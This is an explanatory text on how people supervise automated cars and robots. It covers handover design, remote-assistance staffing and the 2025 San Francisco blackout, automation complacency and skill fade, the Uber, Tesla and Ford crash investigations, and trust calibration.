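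Wray and colleagues tested the approach on road maps of ten cities and showed that the combined plan keeps the car in live states. The guarantee depends on assuming that the car can always abort a handover safely by pulling over, which isn't true on a bridge with no shoulder. Innovation Toronto reported at the time that the team still planned to test the method with human drivers. The map tests therefore show that the planning works, but not that the model of the driver is accurate.

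A robot can alert a person without asking them to take over. Mouaddib, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *A Decision-Theoretic Approach to Cooperative Control and Adjustable Autonomy*, plan separately for requesting the supervisor's attention and for transferring control. A car could ask its driver to look up before a difficult junction, then ask them to take over only if it turned out to need help.

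### Switching or blending control

In the model of Wray and colleagues, exactly one actor is in control at a time. Engineers can instead blend the two inputs:

steering = α · (person's input) + (1 − α) · (machine's input)

The variable α sets the person's share of the steering, from 0 (the machine steers) to 1 (the person steers). Blending can raise α over several seconds instead of switching it from 0 to 1 at once, so that a driver who has just put down a phone takes over gradually.

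Blending works well when the driver and the car steer in roughly the same direction. But suppose a box is lying in the road, and the driver steers 10 degrees left to avoid it while the car steers 10 degrees right. Either choice would be safe by itself, but with equal weights the average is straight ahead, into the box.

Under Regulation 157, control mostly switches between the car and the driver, with some blending. After the car releases control, it may keep correcting the driver's steering, gradually reducing this support as the driver gets used to steering again. It may also weaken or ignore driver input that is about to cause a collision. This seems reasonable, because blending can smooth an agreed handover, but when the car's and driver's inputs conflict, one has to override the other.

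### Who is driving now?

*Mode confusion* means that a person is wrong about what the machine is currently doing. A driver might press the button to start the automation and pick up a phone, not realising that the car has refused because it is raining too hard. Or a driver might switch off a Level 3 system and think they are steering alone, when simpler lane-keeping has taken its place and is still doing part of the steering.

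Under Regulation 157, if the driver tries to start the system when it is unavailable, the car has to show that it is unavailable. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to another mode that keeps steering or controlling its speed. A light near the driver's line of sight has to show when the system is on, and switching it off requires an action that a driver is unlikely to make by accident, such as a double press.

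In many cars, tapping the brake turns cruise control off, so a driver used to that might still assume that braking switches off the whole system. Under the regulation, a driver who brakes firmly without holding the wheel slows the car and triggers a transition demand, but the car continues to steer.

After a crash, investigators can check who was in control, because the car must record each activation, deactivation and transition demand with its cause. The timestamps only need to be accurate to within a second, which is coarse for a handover that takes two or three seconds, but the record must also preserve the order of events.

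### Control that keeps changing hands

A machine that decides by a single threshold can pass control back and forth every few seconds. Suppose a car signals its driver to take over when it detects less than 80 metres of lane markings, and offers to drive again when it detects more. In drizzle, the distance might vary between 75 and 85 metres, so the driver would get one request after another and never settle into driving.

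The usual remedy, which engineers call *hysteresis*, is to set two thresholds. The car might give up control below 80 metres but offer to take it back only above 120. Designers can also add a minimum time between switches or, as in the competence-aware system, a small penalty for each switch. Regulation 157 applies a strict version after a minimum risk manoeuvre, when the driver must restart the engine before turning the system back on.

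With all of these remedies, the person drives some stretches the machine could have handled. The remedies should apply only when control would return to the machine. A driver who has just handed over to the car and sees it drifting towards a barrier needs to be able to take the wheel immediately, even if the last switch was two seconds ago.

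## What happens when a few people support many machines?

A driver who has to be ready to take the wheel and a remote worker who watches one car all day can each serve only one car. A company needs fewer people than machines only if the machines can work unwatched, detect that they need help, and wait safely until somebody replies. One person can then help several machines in turn.

### How many robots can one person serve?

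*Interaction time* is how long a person spends on a robot each time it needs help, including the time to work out what is going on. Neglect time here includes the time the robot works alone before its next request, as well as any delay in the reply that it can tolerate. *Fan-out* is the number of robots one person can serve. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) gives an estimate by Olsen and Wood, which is roughly

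fan-out = neglect time / interaction time

Suppose a delivery robot works alone for nine minutes and then needs one minute of help. One worker can serve about nine such robots, or ten including the one they are helping. If the worker needs another 30 seconds to understand each new scene, a request takes a minute and a half, and the fan-out falls from about nine to about six, not counting the robot being helped.

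The formula assumes that the robots are alike, that their requests arrive at even intervals, and that the worker never takes a break or gives a wrong answer. In Olsen and Wood's own tests with simulated search robots, the benefit of adding more robots levelled off at about eight. They expected this number to depend heavily on the task.

A more capable robot needs less of a person's time. In a remote search-and-rescue task in *Plan or not* (2014), the fan-out was 2.30 for a robot that could plan and 1.66 for one that couldn't. That means people spent about 43% of their time on the first robot and 60% on the second.

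Sharing an operator can also make robots perform worse. In *Non-Prehensile Manipulation in Clutter with Human-In-The-Loop* (2019), one operator guided four robots at once as they moved objects in cluttered scenes. With a limit of five minutes per scene, 20 scenes would take up to 100 minutes of the operator's time if done one at a time, or up to 25 minutes if done four at a time. However, the robots took slightly longer to plan and succeeded less often when they shared the operator.

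### Advice and remote driving

Remote staff can advise a vehicle, which takes seconds, or drive it, which occupies them for as long as it is moving. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) modelled remotely driven freight vehicles. With 0.6 drivers per vehicle, which saved about 40% of the labour cost, every tour finished with almost no queueing because drivers could switch vehicles between trips. With fewer drivers, losses rose steeply. A person who only gives advice may be able to serve dozens of vehicles.

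In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies about their remote staff. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, replied that its staff can only advise. If nobody answers a truck's request, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway.

Robotaxi company Waymo works in a similar way. According to its letter to Markey, the questions range from whether a car is clean to how it should get round an obstacle. The assistants don't watch the cars between requests. Replies take seconds on average, and the car can reject them. Waymo also has a tool that lets staff prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph, but said it had never used it outside training.

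Tesla gives its staff more control. In its letter, Tesla says they may drive a car directly as a last resort. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and can't drive it faster than 10 mph. This lets Tesla move a badly placed car without waiting for somebody to reach it.

The speed limit matters because of *latency*, the delay in sending information between the car and the person. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026) cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a car travels 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 8.7 metres at 65 mph.

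Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 milliseconds for staff in the Philippines. Markey's office considers the longer delay a safety risk. Delay matters less for advice than for driving, because the car still brakes and steers itself and the assistant needs seconds to assess the scene anyway.

Wrong advice is a bigger concern. Markey's office reports that federal investigators looked into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus whose stop sign was out. The car had relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant. A car can reject a suggested path if it detects a cyclist in the way, but if it requests help because it can't interpret the scene, it may be unable to recognize a wrong answer.

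### Seventy assistants for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one assistant for every 43 vehicles. If we assume each request takes 30 seconds, the team can handle up to 140 a minute, or one per vehicle every 21 minutes. The fleet drove over four million miles a week, or about 400 a minute, so the team could handle roughly one request for every three miles driven.

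The real capacity could be quite different. The 70 assistants include specialists who deal with collisions and the police, and each assistant answers only the kinds of request they are certified for. If requests took two minutes instead of 30 seconds, the limit would be one request per vehicle every 86 minutes. But some of the vehicles will be parked at any moment, and Waymo told Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an assistant answers.

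Outsiders can't tell how close the staff are to their limit, because all seven companies refused to tell Markey how often staff step in. Waymo says requests per mile have fallen materially, but treats the numbers as a trade secret. Missy Cummings, an engineering professor at George Mason University, argues in a Futurism article that companies withhold such figures because they would show how limited the systems are.

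Motional, another of the seven, did report one trend to Markey. Help with unusual stationary obstacles made up about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and makes up about 6% now. This suggests that its cars got better at passing obstacles, but the shares don't show whether the total number of interactions fell.

Waymo's ratio may also have changed since February, when it operated in six US cities. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that by August the company was deploying cars to 15, and that the cars still encountered situations they weren't prepared for.

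### Why queues form before the team is fully busy

A team can't work at full load without long delays, because requests arrive at uneven intervals and assistants can't recover idle time when requests pile up. The table shows the average wait before an assistant starts on a request. It uses a standard queueing model in which requests arrive independently at random and take 30 seconds on average to handle.

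| Share of staff time in use | One assistant working alone | 70 assistants sharing a queue |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 minutes | under 1 second |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes | about 1 second |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes | about 5 seconds |
| 99% | 49.5 minutes | about 40 seconds |

A large team copes far better than a small one because somebody usually becomes free within a second, even if a few requests take a long time. This is a good reason to share staff across cities, but it also makes it tempting to run the team close to its limit.

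The table no longer applies if many cars need help at once because of the same cause. Suppose a team gets an average of 100 requests a minute. If the requests arrive independently, the standard deviation is 10, so capacity for 120 a minute leaves a margin of two standard deviations. If they arrive in batches of 50, the average is the same but the standard deviation is about 71, and the same margin requires capacity for about 240. *Beyond Safety Drivers* (Daw, 2019) develops a way to staff remote support centres when requests come in large batches, based on the probability that demand exceeds the team's capacity.

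A busier team also takes much longer to recover from a surge of requests. If 800 cars need help at once, a team of 70 that is normally busy half the time can clear the extra requests in about 11 minutes, while a team of the same size that is normally busy 95% of the time would need almost two hours.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but they sometimes send an assistant a request to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo explains in *Autonomously navigating the real world* that it introduced these checks out of caution during early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages.

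This time, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but they also sent a surge of requests. A Waymo manager told a city hearing in March 2026 that the cars had coped well at first, according to The Voice of San Francisco. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests overloaded the system and replies slowed, leaving some cars stopped at junctions.

Waymo recorded 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes. Just over 800 of its cars entered the affected area that day, so some must have stopped more than once. Waymo suspended its service in the evening and directed the cars to park or return to their depots. According to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

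SFCTA also reports that stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and were once on hold for 53 minutes. Bilal Mahmood, a member of the city's Board of Supervisors, said the law requires an answer within 30 seconds. The head of the city's emergency department complained that its responders had become roadside assistance for Waymo. A Waymo manager conceded at the hearing that "we did not perform well", KTVU reported.

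Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety and professor emeritus at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure. The cars stopped and requested help, as self-driving cars generally do when their software is uncertain, but Waymo couldn't help so many at once. Koopman thought Waymo should have suspended its service as soon as the trouble started, and he asked what would have happened in an earthquake.

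Waymo told the hearing that it hadn't paused immediately because it wanted riders to reach their destinations. That is a good reason to let current trips finish, but Waymo could have refused new bookings in the meantime.

The average rate of crossings doesn't explain the backlog. Spread over the 11 hours from noon to 11 p.m., 7,000 crossings come to about 11 a minute. Even if every crossing had needed a check, 70 assistants taking 30 seconds per request could have handled far more, about 140 a minute. The requests may have arrived in bursts, taken much longer than 30 seconds, or waited for the few staff certified to answer them. Waymo's account doesn't include the number of requests or how long they took.

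Bryant Walker Smith suggests another possible cause in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, written for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. He says he has seen companies in the industry use poor systems for sorting and assigning requests, which can make delays spiral. He also noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others. A car at the back of a line can't move even if its request is answered first, so staff need to know which car to free first.

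### Planning for the whole fleet

Extra staff are an expensive way to prepare for a surge. At 30 seconds per request, answering 800 simultaneous requests within a minute would take 400 assistants. Mahmood wants Waymo to be able to call in many more people in an emergency. That would help in a blackout that lasts for hours, but perhaps not in its first few minutes.

It is more efficient to prevent cars from sending operators the same request hundreds of times. Waymo's fix is to tell its cars about regional power outages so that they can cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". This should reduce the surge in requests, but it also removes a human check, so it is an improvement only if the cars can judge those junctions well enough on their own.

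A company can also reduce the number of cars that might need help. Zoox, a robotaxi company owned by Amazon, told Markey that it monitors how busy its remote staff are and can make fewer robotaxis available, add staff or move work to another centre. A rule like this would put Koopman's advice into practice before the queue grew too long. It has to take effect early, though, because cars already on the road will keep sending requests.

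The San Francisco blackout also knocked out cellular networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Waymo has support centres in four places that can take over each other's work, but none of them can help a car with no signal. The company told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact.

Engineers therefore have to test what happens when many cars use the fallback at once. Each car that waited at a junction could still finish its trip once somebody replied or the road cleared. One waiting car might be a nuisance for a minute or two, but a line of them can block ambulances, fire engines and the crew sent to move the cars. Tesla's remote driving wouldn't solve this quickly either, because each stuck car would occupy one person.

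Smith wants the SAE standard to set a minimum for what counts as a safe stop. He argues that a car may belong at Level 3 rather than Level 4 if it pauses in a traffic lane to wait for help in a way a human driver wouldn't. A better fallback would be for the car to ask for help before entering a junction and pull over if the reply is late. If the kerb is full of stopped cars, the company needs to route its other cars around the area.

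The emergency hotline needs protection from the same surge. Waymo told the city that the surge in requests from its cars had also delayed its answers to first responders. It has since promised to keep a line open during large events and has begun sorting problems by priority. But at the hearing it wouldn't disclose its ratio of staff to cars or say when it would be able to respond faster.

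## Why do people stop watching a machine that mostly works?

Waymo's remote assistants respond to requests from the cars, but a supervisor who watches a machine has to notice problems without a prompt. The better the machine works, the fewer problems there are to notice. *Automation complacency* means monitoring an automated system less well because it has been reliable. *Automation bias* is the related habit of relying on a machine's advice, or its lack of alerts, instead of checking for oneself.

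People with automation bias may fail to act because the machine gave no warning (an *omission error*) or follow its wrong advice (a *commission error*). For example, a supervisor might let the campus delivery robot roll towards a van because the robot raised no alarm, or approve a crossing because its display reads "clear", even though the van is visible in the video. In their 2010 review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey conclude that attention is central to both complacency and automation bias, and that both affect experts as well as beginners.

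### Bainbridge's ironies

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the underlying problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about factories and power plants, with some examples from aircraft. She observed that designers often see human operators as unreliable and try to remove them, but leave them whatever tasks couldn't be automated. These tasks are usually watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

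Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can detect problems for them, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm is broken. Managers sometimes make operators write down readings to keep them alert, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

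The operator also may not know what to look for. A company automates a decision because a computer can make it faster and weigh more factors, so a person can't check each decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it. A car with a slowly deflating tyre might keep steering against the pull until it can't hold the lane, with no earlier sign of trouble for the driver. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

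Taking over is difficult because the operator has to know what has been happening. In plants that people ran by hand, operators sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who takes over from a machine in an emergency has no time to do this and may also be out of practice. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely do the job by hand.

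### What happens to attention

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency affects performance. In a simplified flight simulator, 24 volunteers who weren't pilots had to keep a target centred with a joystick, manage the fuel, and watch engine gauges. An automatic system corrected most gauge faults, and the volunteers had to deal with any it missed.

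For one group, the system's reliability stayed at either 87.5% or about 56%. For the other, it switched between those two values every ten minutes. The volunteers with the changing system had a reason to keep checking it, and they caught 82% of the faults it missed, compared with 33% in the group whose system stayed constant.

People whom Parasuraman and colleagues asked only to watch the gauges detected faults very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability varied. This suggests that people in the first experiment missed faults because they had moved their attention to the joystick and the fuel. A supervisor with only one job may still not stay alert all day, since Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from tasks in which far less happens. Bored supervisors also tend to find a second task, such as looking at a phone.

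Even at its more reliable setting, the automation in this experiment missed one fault in eight, whereas a modern car may go for months without a serious error. Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) came closer to real conditions with a simulator session in which the automation failed only once. People who had other tasks often missed the failure, and missed it more often when it came late in the session.

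People also miss rare things when no automation is involved. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search cluttered images for tools, a task that resembles screening luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% of the images did. So a supervisor may overlook a robot's rare mistake even while looking at the screen, because they have learned from long experience to decide quickly that nothing is wrong.

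### Losing track of the situation

A person who does look up in time may still not understand what is happening. *Situation awareness* means knowing what is around you, what it means and what is likely to happen next. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied situation awareness using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules supplied by specialists, helped people make decisions. People's role ranged from making every decision themselves to leaving every decision to the system. Then the system failed and they had to continue without it.

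People with lower situation awareness took longer to make decisions after the failure. How much control they had kept made a major difference. Those who had relied on full automation had seen the same information as the others but understood it less well. Endsley and Kiris thought this was most likely because they had switched from actively processing information to passively receiving it. Someone who has travelled a route ten times as a passenger may have a similar problem when they first have to drive it.

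To test whether this holds more widely, Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment and calculated a rank correlation, which runs from −1 to +1. A positive value means the measure rose with more automation.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
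| Performance while the automation works | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it fails | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload people reported | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

On average, more automation helped while it worked and hurt performance when it failed. Researchers call this the "lumberjack effect", because taller trees fall further. But performance was worse with more automation in only five of the nine experiments that included a failure.

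The trade-off was much steeper when automation went from analysing information to choosing actions, with a correlation of −0.90 for performance after a failure. This fits Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because people who choose actions themselves have to stay involved. But judging by their individual results, only two of the six experiments in this comparison measured performance after a failure, so the steeper trade-off is a promising finding whose size is not yet established.

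### Does "complacency" explain anything?

Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that experiments of this kind can predict how people will perform in complex workplaces. They argue that a workplace such as a nuclear plant differs in kind from a simple laboratory task, and that researchers should study real settings and build up principles from what they find. When they tested licensed operators in realistic nuclear plant simulators, the expected trade-off didn't appear. This is a serious challenge to applying the meta-analysis's numbers to professionals, since most of its experiments used students. The challenge is weaker for car drivers, who usually have little training in supervising automation.

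Moray and Inagaki (2000) made a different objection, to the word "complacency" itself. Suppose a supervisor watches ten delivery robots, nine of which have never made a mistake. It makes sense to look at the tenth most often. If one of the nine hits a bollard while the supervisor is looking elsewhere, the supervisor hasn't necessarily been careless. To call this complacency, a researcher has to show that the supervisor looked at that robot less often than they should have, given how often each robot fails and how much harm it can do.

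Dekker and Hollnagel went further in 2004 and called complacency a folk model, meaning a familiar label that people mistake for an explanation. If an investigator blames complacency when a driver misses a lorry, and the evidence of complacency is that the driver missed it, the explanation is circular. In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) applied Bainbridge's idea of irony to their own field, arguing that the field's usual remedies (training, procedures, design and more automation) can also make problems worse.

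These criticisms have improved the research. Experimenters can now record where people look or which readings they check, and compare this with what a careful person would need to check. By this measure the effect is real, but calling it "complacency" does little to explain its cause. An employer who blames complacency on a worker's attitude may overlook that the worker had nothing to do for three hours.

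Findings on drivers also vary. Vasta and Biondi (2025) note in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* that some earlier studies found a marked increase in glances away from the road when the car was steering, while others didn't. Results on mental workload were mixed too. How much drivers look away probably depends on the car, the road and how long they have had the system.

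### When a better machine does more harm

Suppose a machine fails once in 1,000 tasks and its supervisor catches 90% of the failures, so it does harm once in 10,000 tasks. Engineers then reduce failures to once in 5,000 tasks, but the supervisor now pays less attention and catches only 40% of them. Harm rises to about once in 8,300 tasks. The table shows this example and two others, all with invented numbers.

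| Per million tasks | Failures | Share caught | Interventions | Harmful failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original machine | 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 100 |
| Better machine, less attention | 200 | 40% | 80 | 120 |
| Better machine, some attention | 200 | 60% | 120 | 80 |
| Much better machine, nobody watching | 50 | 0% | 0 | 50 |

If f is the failure rate and c is the share of failures that the supervisor catches, the rate of harm is

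f · (1 − c)

An improvement reduces harm if it cuts the failure rate by a larger factor than it raises the share of failures the supervisor misses. In the example, the supervisor missed 10% of failures before the improvement. Failures then fall by a factor of five, so harm falls as long as the supervisor now misses less than half of them.

A supervisor can't miss more than 100% of failures, so a large enough improvement in the machine reduces harm even if nobody watches it. If the supervisor originally missed one failure in ten, the machine has to fail less than a tenth as often to guarantee this. If the supervisor missed only one in a hundred, it has to fail less than a hundredth as often. A good supervisor therefore makes the early stage safer, but also widens the range of improvements that could do more harm overall if the supervisor stops paying attention.

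Interventions fall by 91% from the first row of the table to the second, but harm rises by 20%, so counting interventions would again hide the danger. The formula also treats all failures alike. If engineers fix the easy failures first, the remaining ones may be more harmful, or harder for an equally attentive person to spot.

### A test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a paid operator at the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

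The operator had been looking at her phone and looked up about a second before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also criticized Uber for not recognizing the risk of complacency and for doing too little to prevent it. Some months before the crash, Uber had reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one. When Uber's software was driving, the company also disabled Volvo's built-in emergency braking.

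The operator in the crash did what researchers would predict of anyone in her position. Watching the road was her job, and she was trained for it, but the car had needed nothing from her most of the time. An employer therefore can't rely only on a rule against phones, although this doesn't excuse her for watching a phone.

### Investigations of Tesla and Ford

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, spent almost three years investigating Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. When it closed the investigation in April 2024, it had reviewed 956 crashes. In 211 of them, the car hit something ahead that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. By then, Tesla had recalled more than two million cars in the United States to add warnings and controls. NHTSA immediately opened a new inquiry into whether the recall had been enough.

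The latest detailed findings are in NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), which covers two crashes in early 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E was using BlueCruise, which steers and controls speed while the driver's hands are off the wheel. Both cars hit stationary vehicles at night at more than 70 mph, and neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered before impact.

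A camera in the first car, in San Antonio, Texas, had recorded where the driver was looking. These were his last five seconds:

| Where the driver looked | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Infotainment screen | 1.4 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Infotainment screen | 1.6 |
| Road | 0.4 |
| Infotainment screen | 1.0 |
| Road | 0.2 |

The car travelled about 167 metres in that time, and the driver looked at the road for one second in total. None of his glances was long enough for him to recognize the stationary car as a hazard. But each one reset the timer for his own car's attention warning, so the system classed him as attentive.

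In the second crash, in Philadelphia, the driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone. The NTSB attributed her failure to respond to alcohol, possibly made worse by cannabis, and to distraction, probably by her phone. It attributed the distraction to overreliance on the automation. Ford's camera couldn't tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at a phone held in front of it. Because the crash had so many causes, it is weak evidence of how automation affects a sober driver who is obeying the limit. The San Antonio crash is a clearer case, although the driver of the stationary car had been drinking.

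The drivers shared the blame with Ford, which NTSB criticized for letting drivers switch off automatic emergency braking and use BlueCruise without the feature that limits the car's speed. But NTSB concluded that both crashes were probably beyond what the cars' collision-avoidance systems could handle at the time. A driver would have been wrong to assume that the car would brake for anything in its path. According to WardsAuto, NHTSA's defects office also opened an investigation.

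These cases can't show how often drivers stop watching. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Tesla submitted 2,439 reports of crashes involving Level 2 systems, about 85% of the US total. Most Tesla cars send crash data to the company automatically, so this share doesn't mean that Tesla's system is the most dangerous. Ford learned about one of its two fatal crashes from an online message board and about the other from investigators. The NTSB concludes that the national database probably leaves out many crashes.

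### How drivers change over a month

To find out how ordinary drivers behave, not just those who crash, researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which US insurers fund, lent cars to 20 people for a month. Some had a Volvo that could both steer and control its speed. By the end of the month, those drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as at the start. Once used to the system, they were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel while it was on as when they drove manually.

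In a later IIHS study, 14 people drove Teslas with Autopilot for a month. They covered more than 12,000 miles with the system on and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, or about one every three miles. Over time they responded sooner, so fewer warnings escalated. But they also looked away and did other things more often as they learned how long they had before the next warning.

Both studies were small. The participants also knew that cameras were recording them, but being recorded would normally make people behave better, so it can't easily explain why they became less attentive.

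### Does skill fade as well?

A person who watches closely still needs the skill to take over. Bainbridge pointed out that physical skills decline without use, especially the timing and strength of control movements. An operator who takes over after months of watching may overcorrect, then struggle to tell whether the problem comes from the plant or from their own actions. The first people to watch an automated plant had run it by hand, but she worried that their successors would never have learned to.

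Tests of airline pilots suggest that thinking skills suffer more than hand control. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with less and less help from the automation. The pilots could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand fairly well, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next step in the route, and recognizing a failed instrument. A remote worker who has to rescue a delivery robot may therefore lose the ability to understand an odd scene before losing the ability to steer.

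In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and an AI system can highlight growths that might become cancerous. In a 2025 study that caused alarm, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish centres introduced such a system. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The doctors were all experienced, and each period lasted only three months.

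If AI caused the drop, doctors who got used to the highlighting had become worse at searching for themselves. But the study was observational, so something else may have caused it. The detection rate in examinations with AI was 25.3%, also lower than the rate before the system arrived. An aid that normally helps doctors find more growths shouldn't lower the total, so the later patients may have had fewer growths, or the doctors may have been busier. The study justifies a controlled trial, but it doesn't prove that AI makes doctors less skilled within three months.

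### Which remedies work?

Driver-monitoring cameras can detect a driver who looks away for a long time, a big improvement on sensors that only check for a hand on the wheel. The San Antonio crash shows the danger of software that judges each glance separately. Designers could require the driver to look at the road for, say, two seconds before the timer resets, or limit the total time spent looking away. NTSB wants US performance standards for these systems and notes that IIHS and Europe's car-safety rating programme already apply stricter tests. But even a perfect camera can't tell whether a driver who is looking at the road is paying attention to it.

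*Planted faults.* Airport security software sometimes adds weapons to X-ray images of real bags and alerts staff if they miss one. This keeps targets from becoming too rare. It also measures how many targets people miss, which is the number companies most need and rarely have. Wolfe and colleagues later found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, helped people find rare ones afterwards.

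Bainbridge warned against making the computer fail more often, because operators would stop trusting it and end up doing the work twice. A company can test the person without making the machine fail. For example, it could show a remote supervisor a recorded near miss, then immediately reveal that it was a test, but no comparable test is safe for someone in a moving car.

*Periodic manual work.* Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control every shift. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested something similar in their flight simulator. They gave the engine gauges back to the volunteers for ten minutes in the middle of a session, and the volunteers were better at catching the automation's failures afterwards. Manual periods require some of the human work that the automation was meant to save. They also add risk if the machine is much safer than the person, in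 which case practice in a simulator is better.

*Training on failures.* *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* reports that simple practice doesn't overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. Training that includes failures can still help. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some people experience failures of a diagnostic aid while they were learning to use it, and only told others that it might fail. Those who had experienced failures checked the aid's advice more thoroughly, though still not completely. So a new supervisor should see the robot fail several times in training, but nobody should expect the effect to last through years of uneventful work.

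None of these experiments followed people for more than a small part of a working life. Planted faults are the most promising option for remote supervisors because planting them can continue for as long as the job lasts.

### Should people supervise at all?

Some companies keep the supervised stage and enforce attention. They argue that a Level 2 car can help drivers now, that an attentive driver compensates for its weaknesses, and that engineers learn from millions of miles that would otherwise take decades to collect. Designers can also fix most of the faults that NTSB found in BlueCruise. But IIHS and its sister organization reported in 2024 that they had found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, beyond the benefit of features such as emergency braking. If that is right, the main benefit is convenience, which has to be weighed against any extra risk from inattention.

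In 2012 Waymo, then a project inside Google, lent employees cars that drove themselves on motorways but needed supervision. The employees had promised to watch the road and knew a camera was filming them, but one turned round at 65 mph to search the back seat for a charger. John Krafcik, later Waymo's chief executive, said that others napped or put on make-up, and that they had lost the awareness they would need to take over. The company gave up on cars that customers would have to supervise and aimed for ones that would never need a passenger to drive.

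This avoids asking the public to keep watch, which people are bad at. But Waymo still needed test drivers for years while it developed the cars, and the Tempe crash shows that paid staff can stop watching too. Employers can at least put two people in a car, limit shifts, review the recordings and run surprise tests of attention. A carmaker can't do any of this with its customers. Skipping the stage is also expensive, because the company earns little until its cars can handle their own failures. A rival could argue that people die on the roads in the meantime, but that argument holds only if supervised cars prevent more deaths than they cause.

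In a third approach, the person drives and the machine monitors, stepping in only to prevent a crash. Toyota's research institute has worked on this under the name Guardian, and automatic emergency braking is a simple version. Computers don't get bored, so each side does what it is good at, and the driver stays in practice. Automatic emergency braking also has stronger evidence of safety than partial automation does. IIHS has found that cars with it and collision warnings rear-end other vehicles about half as often as cars without them.

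But the guard doesn't reduce human work at all. A courier who steers every delivery robot past every crosswalk will stay alert, and the company will need one courier per robot. For a company that wants fewer people, the role is most useful temporarily. Engineers can run the automatic system without giving it control while a person drives, and compare its choices with the person's. They can't see what would have followed from the machine's choices, but nobody has to spend the day waiting for a rare failure.

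## How can people's trust match what the machine can do?

*Trust calibration* is the match between how much people trust a machine and what it can do. Trust can be too high, as when a driver watches a film while a Level 2 car steers, or too low, as when a supervisor overrides a delivery robot at crosswalks it could handle. Designers have tried to improve calibration with displays, explanations, warnings and apologies, and with robots that estimate how much a person trusts them.

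### Trust is an attitude, reliance is a behaviour

In their 2004 review *Trust in automation*, Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behavior, such as letting the robot cross without checking the video. Trust influences reliance but doesn't fully determine it. A remote worker may steer a robot they trust because switching on the automation takes longer than the job, or let a robot they doubt cross because five others are waiting.

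*Overtrust* means trusting a machine beyond its abilities, and it leads to misuse. In one of Lee and See's examples, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty didn't intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. *Distrust* means trusting a machine less than it deserves, and it leads to disuse, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers.

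Lee and See describe the match between trust and ability in three ways:

- *Calibration* is whether the level of trust fits the machine's ability.
- *Resolution* is how much trust changes when ability changes. It is poor if a supervisor trusts a robot that fails once in ten crossings almost as much as one that fails once in a thousand.
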